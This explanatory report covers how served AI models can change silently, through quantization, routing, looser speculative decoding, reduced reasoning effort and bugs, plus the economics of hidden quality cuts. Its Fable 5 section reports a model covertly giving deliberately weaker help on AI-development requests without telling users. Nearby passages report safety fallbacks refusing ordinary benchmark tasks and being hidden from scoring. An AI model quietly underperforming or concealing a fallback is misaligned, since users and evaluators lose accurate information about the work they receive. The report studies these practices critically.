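# Detecting silent downgrades in deployed AI models and what they mean for safety guarantees

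## What is a silent downgrade, and how can a model change while its name stays the same?

A silent downgrade is a change that lowers the quality or safety of an AI model in service without clear notice to its users. Most of these models are large language models, programs that write text piece by piece in reply to a prompt. Few people run the biggest ones themselves. Most users send requests over the internet to a provider, which may be the model's developer, a cloud host, or a reseller that passes requests on to others. The provider controls the hardware, software and settings, while the user sees the model's name, the price and the answer.

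That arrangement lets a provider substitute one model for another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) define the problem formally in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The advertised model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, P_spec(y|x). The endpoint, which is the address where software reaches a named model from one provider, produces answers with probabilities P_actual(y|x). The provider is honest if the two agree for every prompt that users might send. A dishonest or careless provider might serve a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy of the advertised model, a retrained variant, or another developer's model. The obvious reason is profit, but Cai and colleagues also mention that a provider may send requests to a less busy related model when the advertised one is busy.

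This definition compares behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a narrower one, in which a model has changed if its internal numbers differ between two dates. The behavioural definition suits users better because a provider can deliver a different product by altering the instructions or software around the model, without changing those numbers. Users care about the served model, which includes everything that shapes the answer to a request. Many changes to it are improvements rather than downgrades.

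### The path of a request

An app may buy a model's answers through OpenRouter instead of dealing with the model's developer. OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 60 providers and 500 models, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* says that, by default, the gateway estimates what a good response would cost at each provider, also considers speed, spare capacity and reliability, and picks at random among the highest-ranked providers. Two requests for the same model can therefore reach different companies' machines. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, those companies may also store it at different numerical precisions. Customers can filter by precision, but there is no such filter by default, and one of the listed precision values is "unknown".

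Before the model receives the question, the app or the provider adds a system prompt with standing instructions on tone, tools and limits. A shorter system prompt, or one that asks for brief answers, saves computing on every request. A router may then choose which of several models answers, and sending questions that look easy to a cheap model is an effective way to cut costs. Load balancing, by contrast, chooses among machines that run the same model. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes balancing by geography, capacity and chip type, which cut serving costs considerably without swapping models.

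The model proper is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. For each position in the answer, the software runs the text so far through the weights and computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the sampling temperature. If only two tokens were possible, with scores 2 and 1, the more likely one would have a probability of about 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, which is about −0.31 for the more likely token in this example. Some providers return log probabilities with the answer. These are useful to anyone checking an endpoint because they can shift while the chosen token stays the same. Chauvin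 and colleagues got them from 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and every token of it takes computing time. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this reasoning a model does. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, it is a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger model got 92.5% right at high effort, 80.0% at medium and 50.4% at low. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, its score fell only from 90.0% at high effort to 85.9% at low, and on one set of health conversations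 it did no worse at low effort than at high. A provider that quietly moved the default from high to low would save a lot of computing time, and customers with mostly factual questions might never notice.

Finally, some model names are aliases, which the provider points at newer snapshots as they appear. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new snapshot in August, October and November 2026, and warns in its changelog that it will keep doing so. It also updates some models without renaming them, and announced such an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in its release notes on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026). A name without a date can be either an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration the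 company does not update. However, Anthropic adds that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic around a fixed model can change, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, using fewer bits. If a model has 70 billion weights and each is stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), the weights take up 70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB of memory. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, they take up 35 GB.

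The real figure is somewhat higher. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so small groups of weights share a scale factor that stretches those values to the right range, and these factors also take up memory. In the system behind *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026), one 16-bit factor for every 128 weights added about 1.1 GB, and the 70-billion-weight model still fitted on a single 40 GB accelerator chip. The MXFP4 format shares an 8-bit factor among 32 weights, so it uses 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4 uses 4.50 because it shares each factor among only 16 weights. *QATFactory* (2026) notes that the larger groups and coarser factors of MXFP4 can make quality harder to preserve, so two endpoints that both advertise "4-bit" may differ in quality.

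Measured memory use is close to what the arithmetic predicts, with some overhead. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), peak memory for models of 70 and 72 billion weights fell from 141.7–146.3 GB at 16 bits to 41.0–43.0 GB at 4 bits. For one of them, that is 29% of the original instead of the theoretical 25%, because scale factors and working memory take up additional space. A model that had needed two 80 GB accelerators was now small enough for one 48 GB device. But it was slower with the software in that test, processing roughly 5 prompts a second compared with about 9 for versions that kept 16-bit storage, so using less memory does not automatically make answers cheaper.

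The loss of quality depends on the model and the method, and averages can hide it. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), moving from 8 bits to 4 bits cut the minimum memory of A.X K2, a large model evaluated mainly in Korean and English, from 646 GB to 370 GB. Its average score over eleven benchmarks fell only from 78.95 to 78.19, but its scores on the two mathematics tests each fell by about 2.5 points, while its score on one of the two coding tests improved. General benchmarks do not show whether a model's refusals of harmful requests hold up as well.

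A 4-bit model can be the original version rather than a reduced copy of a better one. Developers can round the weights during training in the same way the serving software will later, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. OpenAI did this in the later training of gpt-oss, with more than 90% of the weights in MXFP4. Kimi (2026) reported at the launch of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, that the Chinese developer Moonshot had done the same from the fine-tuning stage onward. The 4-bit version of each model is the advertised one, so a host that serves it withholds nothing. Converting the file to 16 bits would take up more memory without adding information. Identifying a downgrade therefore means comparing the served precision with the precision the developer trained and tested for, rather than looking at the number of bits alone.

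### Savings that should leave the answers alone

Providers can cut some costs without giving the user less. The simplest way is prompt caching. When many requests begin with the same instructions, the provider stores the computation for that shared beginning and reuses it.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. The main model assigns token x a probability p(x), and the draft model assigns it q(x). *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) sets out the exact version, in which the software accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

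Drafting tokens this way leaves the main model's output probabilities unchanged. The draft model proposes token x with probability q(x), and x is accepted with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so it arrives by acceptance with probability min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, p(x) − q(x)) over all tokens. This cancels the rescaling in the replacement distribution, so x arrives as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The two probabilities add up to p(x), the main model's own probability for x. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) points out that with N proposed tokens, each pass of the main model yields between one and N + 1 tokens. OpenAI credits a better draft model with a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency for GPT-5.6.

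The guarantee no longer holds if a provider loosens the acceptance rule to gain more speed. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) analyses one such rule, available in NVIDIA's serving software TensorRT-LLM, for the case where the main model would always choose its top token. The software accepts a draft token if its probability exceeds some fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is one half, a draft token with a probability of 30% is accepted even when the top token has 50%, although the main model alone would never have chosen it. Both the strict and the loosened versions are called speculative decoding, so a provider can say it uses the technique without revealing whether the answers have changed.

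Rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chips, falls in between. OpenAI reports that this work and related improvements reduced the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%. A new kernel should compute the same function as the old one, but it may round differently, which can affect the model's output.

### Why the same weights can give different text

A language model performs billions of floating-point sums. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

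A machine makes the same rounding errors each time it runs the same batch of work. But a server handles many users' requests together, so the batch size depends on how busy it is, and the kernels split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, 2025) traces most of the variation in outputs to this. In He's test, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Those kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model, though He had not fully optimized them.

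*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also change a model's responses. The effect is largest in reasoning models, because a small rounding difference early on can send a long chain of thought in another direction and affect the final accuracy. Log probabilities also vary. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the values fluctuate around their averages.

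Getting a different answer to the same question a day later is therefore very weak evidence of a downgrade. Showing that an endpoint has changed requires comparing distributions over many answers and finding a difference that stands out from this background noise.

### Motive and notice

Most of these mechanisms suggest that providers degrade models to cut costs, but they also do so by accident. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' image understanding. It advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Cost-cutting measures can also go wrong. In the clinical tests, one 8-bit method produced garbled output on two models with 70 billion weights each.

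A provider may also restrict a model for safety reasons, or move a request away from it, when the subject looks dangerous. This can affect a lot of ordinary work. In Kimi's comparison of rival models, Claude Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks in one software-engineering benchmark, which Kimi says may have lowered its score. In another benchmark, 10% of the tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's guard against cyber misuse. A user who gets a weaker answer usually cannot tell whether the cause was a safeguard, a bug or an effort to cut costs.

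How openly a provider discloses a change does not depend on its motive. Some changes come with a dated announcement, and others are trade-offs that customers knowingly accept. For example, OpenAI takes 40% off its standard rates for customers who let a request wait up to eight hours, and the model stays the same. Other changes appear only in a document that few users read, such as a reseller's precision setting or a general remark that infrastructure updates may affect behaviour. A general remark is poor notice because users cannot tell from it that their model changed on a particular day. Some changes are not disclosed at all. A late announcement helps only from that day on, so the image bug was a silent downgrade until OpenAI announced the fix.

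Anyone who depends on a served model also needs to know whether people outside the provider can tell that it has changed and, if it has, whether the safety results from before the change still apply. The second question is easy to overlook because regulators, as Chauvin and colleagues observe, check compliance at the start and then assume that the endpoint keeps serving the same model.

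## Which silent changes have providers been shown to make?

The best-documented silent changes are those that providers have admitted to, usually after weeks of user complaints. Anthropic has unknowingly served faulty versions of its Claude models. It has also lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool and deliberately weakened some answers without telling users. Researchers have detected other undisclosed changes by testing endpoints from outside, but providers' admissions also give the cause and exact dates. No provider in the cases below admitted to degrading a model simply to save money, although some users suspect it.

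### Worse, or only different?

Users were making similar complaints in 2023. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

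Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have got full marks. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the March version called almost all of them prime too, while the June version called almost everything composite. Neither version could identify primes, and the update had only changed the model's usual guess. The June version also scored lower on writing working code because it put formatting marks around its programs, and the test tried to run those marks as code.

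Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability (what it can do with the right prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). An update can change behaviour without reducing capability. This answers the claim that GPT-4 had lost ability, but it is little help to a customer whose software ran the model's generated code directly and stopped working in June. The change was also not entirely silent, because both versions had dates in their names and software customers could choose between them.

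### Three faults at once

Claude users had a stronger case in August 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that serve Claude. The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

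Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, after 30 days. By then, about 30% of users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, had sent at least one message that went to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more than others. On Google's cloud platform, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Customers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether Sonnet 4 had got worse, depending on where they bought it.

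The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. The fault lasted until August 28 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The third fault was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To choose the next token, the serving software first finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that should only have made mistakes among the least likely tokens. The bug sometimes made it drop the most likely token instead. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until engineers removed the workaround in late August. The same prompt could then work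 in one request and fail in the next. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and its account of the faults is consistent with this. Still, the approximate method was meant to save computing time, and the company replaced it with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

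Users noticed the problems first. In *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, Anthropic confirmed two of the bugs on September 9, five weeks after the first one began, and thanked users for their detailed reports. Three days later, it added that one of these bugs had also affected Claude Opus 3. In *Anthropic status* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison points out that the company had already reported an earlier fault, which affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

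Anthropic's own benchmarks, safety evaluations and other checks missed the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss it. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, an outside programmer quoted by InfoQ, was unimpressed by the emphasis on evaluations and criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately.

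### Less reasoning in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained again, and this time one cause was a deliberate change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that at high reasoning effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the app seemed frozen. On March 4, the company lowered the default effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks and used less of each customer's usage allowance.

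The weights stayed the same, and users could go back to high effort with a single command. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the model's behaviour had changed but not its capability. The default still mattered a great deal because most users kept it, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

Whether the change was silent is disputed. Anthropic announced the new default in Claude Code's changelog the same day and recommended medium effort for most tasks. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, told users that the app had notified them in a dialog that let them opt out, and had also displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. But one user replied that they had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

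The notice was also incomplete. The March changelog entry mentioned only Max and Team subscribers, but the April 7 entry recorded a change in the default from medium to high effort for several other groups, including Enterprise customers and those who paid by usage. Medium had evidently been the default for those groups too.

Anthropic says it reversed the decision on April 7, but the changelog entry for that day leaves out individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Those subscribers' default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 went back to high only in version 2.1.117, according to Anthropic's release notes. ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates that version to April 22, so the lower default lasted seven weeks for Max subscribers rather than five.

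The second change was a faulty optimization. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made them cheaper to resume. A bug made the software do this on every later turn instead of once per session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the prompt cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowance unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

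Losing earlier reasoning may substantially lower a model's performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high on a set of abstract puzzles when it kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction, which condenses a long history to fit in the context window. The increase reflects both settings, so it does not measure the effect of deleting reasoning alone.

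The third change, made on April 16, added a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. It then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a user who found brevity instructions in the prompt after the withdrawal.

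The 3% covers only the brevity instruction, and Anthropic's account gives no figure for the other two changes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. The two numbers measure different things, and the loss for a typical user remains unknown.

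One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had become quicker to edit files without researching first and was reasoning less deeply. Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning by default, so it was missing from the stored transcripts, and that this had probably affected the analysis. He also pointed to a February 9 change that let Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning. His objection is fair, but hiding the reasoning also made Claude Code harder to audit, shortly before users had reason to do so.

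Anthropic's explanations changed over time. Nolan writes that the company at first implied nothing was wrong, then defended the changes as a response to slow answers and feedback about token use, and only later published its full account. Many users suspected that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but has said it does not purposely degrade its models.

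Cherny described medium effort as the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users. But on a fixed-price subscription, a setting that saves customers tokens also saves the provider computing time, so the effort change alone doesn't show which benefit Anthropic had in mind.

Anthropic says none of the three changes affected its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. Anyone monitoring Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse answers.

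The changelog also records a bug that replaced the model itself. Claude Code can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are separate runs of a model, and users can choose which model these use. On March 11, Anthropic fixed the bug, which had "silently downgraded" some subagents to older model versions on three cloud platforms. The entry doesn't include how long the bug lasted or how many requests it affected. OpenAI had a comparable problem in August 2025, when a broken router made GPT-5 seem less capable at launch.

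Experiments may also cause silent changes. In July 2026, news aggregators reported that users of GPT-5.6 Sol had read a hidden reasoning value of 128 where they had previously seen 960. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that experiments had temporarily changed the value. His statement confirms the change, but the evidence is weaker than for Claude Code. The lower value does not show how much less the model reasoned or whether its answers got worse.

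### A safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it intended one of the model's restrictions to go unnoticed. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, explains that if a request touched on dangerous areas of cybersecurity or biology, the system passed it to a less powerful model and told the user. Fable 5 still answered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but it gave deliberately weaker help without warning the user.

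Anthropic disclosed the restriction only in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests at release. It estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, and argued that enforcing its terms this way would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break them. Anthropic expected the measure to have minimal effect on the model's behaviour otherwise, according to the system card passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

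The restriction was aimed at one group, so the average share of traffic affected is not very informative. Someone who trained language models for a living might encounter it every day, even if a hospital or a bank never did.

The reaction was swift and mostly hostile. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected to losing access to cutting-edge tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov complained that customers were paying premium prices for degraded output.

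Some of the criticism had little to do with secrecy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. That objection would apply equally if the model refused openly, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* treats withholding capabilities as a separate cause of the anger.

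Anthropic apologised and agreed to end the secrecy within about a day. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, it promised that requests flagged for this reason would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and that software customers would receive a reason for each refusal. It said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, and making one robust enough to withstand that takes time. A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, it said, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company warned that users might now see more harmless requests blocked while it refined the system. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

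This argument has some merit, because a person who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, while a person who gets a mediocre answer may not realise there is anything to get around. But honest users may not realise it either, and they cannot report false positives they don't know about. This makes the claim of very few false positives hard for outsiders to check.

Even the open fallback was easy to miss in automated work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a case from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that AI models carry out with tools. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and that the switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response. Software that read only the response would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators therefore reported separate results for tasks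 that Fable 5 completed alone.

### Complaints without a confirmed cause

Many complaints never lead to an admission from the provider. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems* (2026), a paying customer writes on OpenAI's forum that GPT-5.6 suddenly began to malfunction around August 31. Support staff confirmed an outage around then and said it was over, but the customer says the problems continued. Some users also complained in September about the newly released GPT-6 Astra, and those problems have no confirmed cause either.

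User reports that a model has got worse might reflect a silent downgrade, but they might also come from harder tasks, longer conversations or bad luck, since a model's answers vary anyway. People who get a run of bad answers are more likely to post about it than people who notice nothing, so the number of complaints on a forum is a poor guide to how common a problem is.

Both sets of complaints about Claude turned out to have real causes, even though Anthropic's tests had missed them. In March 2026, Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. It eventually found them with the help of users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Such examples are harder to produce for GPT-6 Astra because users cannot set its temperature to 0.

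## What can economics say about quality cuts that buyers cannot see?

A provider that quietly serves a cheaper model gains only while its customers keep paying the old price. How long they do so depends on how soon they notice the change and how they respond. Economists have studied the same problem in used cars, car repairs and medicine. Their work suggests that providers have good reason to protect the qualities users notice, and much less reason to protect safety.

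### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that hidden quality can shut down a market. Suppose the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, owners value a car at x, and buyers value it at 1.5x. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But only the owner knows x. At a price p, owners sell only cars worth less than p to them, so the average car on offer has a quality of p/2. A buyer values that car at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price. Lowering the price drives the best remaining cars out of the market, so no cars are sold at any price.

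Akerlof used his model to argue that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money cheated buyers lose and the honest trades that never happen because buyers cannot tell them from dishonest ones.

Companies that host open-weight models face a similar problem. Running a 16-bit model as released takes more memory than running a 4-bit copy. If customers cannot tell the difference, they have no reason to pay extra for the better version, and the honest host either loses orders or starts quantizing too. Akerlof adds that when buyers judge sellers by a market-wide average, the reward for one seller's good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. A gateway that picks hosts at random creates nearly the same situation, since a customer who gets a poor answer may blame the model and never learn which company ran it.

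Still, a market where one gateway has more than 60 providers has hardly shut down. Unlike someone who sells a used car of fixed quality once, a provider chooses what to serve every day and wants the same customers back next month.

### What can a buyer judge?

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. One of their examples was removing an appendix, which is worthwhile only if the appendix was diseased. Repair services were another, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*.

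*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists use the term "credence goods" for two different situations. In the first, customers can see the result but do not know what they needed. For example, a car owner can tell that the car runs after a repair, but not whether it needed the new part. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins.

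A model is an experience good when users can check its answers. Programmers can run the code it writes and see whether it works, though some defects take months to appear. The same model is closer to a credence good for someone who asks about a contract but knows no law.

Routers and automatic reasoning settings make the provider resemble a mechanic, who decides what the car needs and also sells the repair. The literature distinguishes three ways to exploit that position, and each has a counterpart in AI:

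- Undertreatment is a repair that does not fix the problem. A provider undertreats when it sends a hard question to a small model or cuts the reasoning short.
- Overtreatment is a repair that costs more than it is worth to the customer. A provider that charges by the token could overtreat by reasoning at length about an easy question.
- Overcharging means billing for work that nobody did. Running a cheap model under an expensive model's name is overcharging.

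Customers may not notice a loss of safety even while using the model. A hospital may want a model that refuses to help with weapons, but if its staff never ask about weapons, they won't see the refusals weaken. Many of the people at risk are not customers, and a user who wants a harmful answer would regard weaker refusals as an improvement. So even if customers knew about a loss of safety, some would not penalize the provider for it, unlike buyers who learn that a used car has a hidden defect.

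### When is a reputation worth keeping?

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the hope of future sales is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces the seller's promises and that managers do not value honesty for its own sake.

A simplified version of their argument fits an AI provider. Suppose that it earns a margin m each month from honest service and could save a further s each month by cheating. Customers find out after T months. The saving then ends, and a share L of the customers leave for good, taking that share of the margin with them. The interest rate is r per month. If the money arrives at the end of each month, T months of cheating are worth this much today:

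s × (1 − (1+r)^−T) / r

The lost business costs nothing until month T has passed. Its value today is:

L × m × (1+r)^−T / r

Multiplying both by r(1+r)^T shows that cheating pays if

s × ((1+r)^T − 1) > L × m.

With r = 1%, T = 6 and L = 5%, the left side is about 0.0615s and the right side is 0.05m, so cheating pays if s is more than about 0.8m. If customers find out after one month (T = 1), s must exceed 5m. The table gives the smallest monthly saving s that makes cheating pay, as a multiple of the monthly margin m, for r = 1%.

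| Share of customers who leave | Found out after 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 16.5 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.65 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Suppose a provider charges a customer $10 a month and spends $8 serving them, so m is $2. If customers take six months to detect cheating and 5% then leave, cheating becomes profitable once it saves $1.63 a month, about a fifth of the serving cost. If they take one month, the provider would have to save $10 a month, more than the $8 it spends. Faster detection therefore deters cheating even if customers are no more likely to leave. When r is small, the saving needed to make cheating profitable is roughly Lm/(rT), so halving the time to detection raises this threshold about as much as doubling the share of customers who leave.

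T may be about a month for faults that users notice in their work. Anthropic confirmed two of its bugs in September 2025, five weeks after the first one began. The delay gives a rough idea of T, but the bugs were accidents, so they are not evidence that providers are tempted to cut quality.

The formula assumes constant demand, but a provider in a fast-growing market has more future business to lose. It also assumes that customers find out about the quality cut for certain on a known date, that those who stay pay the same price as before, and that the provider cannot start again under another name. Customers must also know which provider is to blame. Klein and Leffler note that when customers cannot identify the firm behind a product, the whole industry bears the loss from poor quality, and quality declines. This is a serious limitation when a gateway chooses the host.

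A seller's profit margin matters as much as whether customers can detect cheating. Klein and Leffler first assumed that every customer hears of the cheating after one period and never buys from the firm again. Even then, a firm whose price only just covers its costs will cheat, because it has no future profit to lose. Customers can trust a seller only if its price is far enough above cost that it earns more by keeping them than by cheating them. Money spent on a brand or specialised equipment has a similar effect, because a firm that loses its customers cannot recover that money. By this reasoning, a famous developer has more to lose than a small reseller that rents its chips by the hour.

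A price war among hosts may therefore save customers money while making cheating more tempting. If a heavy user on a flat-price subscription costs more to serve than they pay, the margin m is negative for that user, and the provider would be better off without them. Only the prospect of higher margins later, or of complaints that reach other customers, then discourages the provider from cutting that user's quality.

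Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the margin has to be. In the basic model all customers react to a cut in quality, so L = 1, and with a delay of T periods the seller must earn at least s × ((1+r)^T − 1) to stay honest. Shapiro then supposed that in each period there is a probability γ that customers fail to observe the true quality, in which case the seller's reputation stays as it was. The margin needed becomes

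m = r × s / (1 − γ).

The working paper gives a safety feature as an example of a quality that is hard to detect even after purchase. With r = 1% and γ = 0, meaning customers always detect a quality cut, a margin of 1% of the saving is enough to deter the seller from making one. If customers miss the cut 99% of the time, the margin has to equal the whole saving. At 99.9%, it has to be ten times the saving, and few sellers earn margins close to that.

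Shapiro's model also supports minimum standards. A legal floor limits how far a cheating seller can cut quality, which reduces the gain from cheating and lets honest sellers charge a smaller premium. But customers who wanted a cheaper, poorer product can no longer buy one. That is a real loss for users of an ordinary chatbot, but the restriction is easier to justify when the cheaper product puts other people at risk.

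Even when reputation works, it does not raise quality to the level that informed buyers would get. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), Shapiro showed that sellers who choose their quality once and for all choose a lower level than this, because reputation rewards good quality only after a delay.

### Measuring a price rise when the price stays the same

A provider's savings from a downgrade may be quite different from the customer's loss. Government statisticians have to account for the customer's loss when they compile a price index, because a worse product at the same price is a hidden price rise.

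Their basic tool is the matched-model index, where "model" means any version of a product, such as one type of washing machine. Price collectors find the same n items each month and average the changes, often with a geometric mean:

I = [(p₁ₜ / p₁ₜ₋₁) × … × (pₙₜ / pₙₜ₋₁)]^(1/n)

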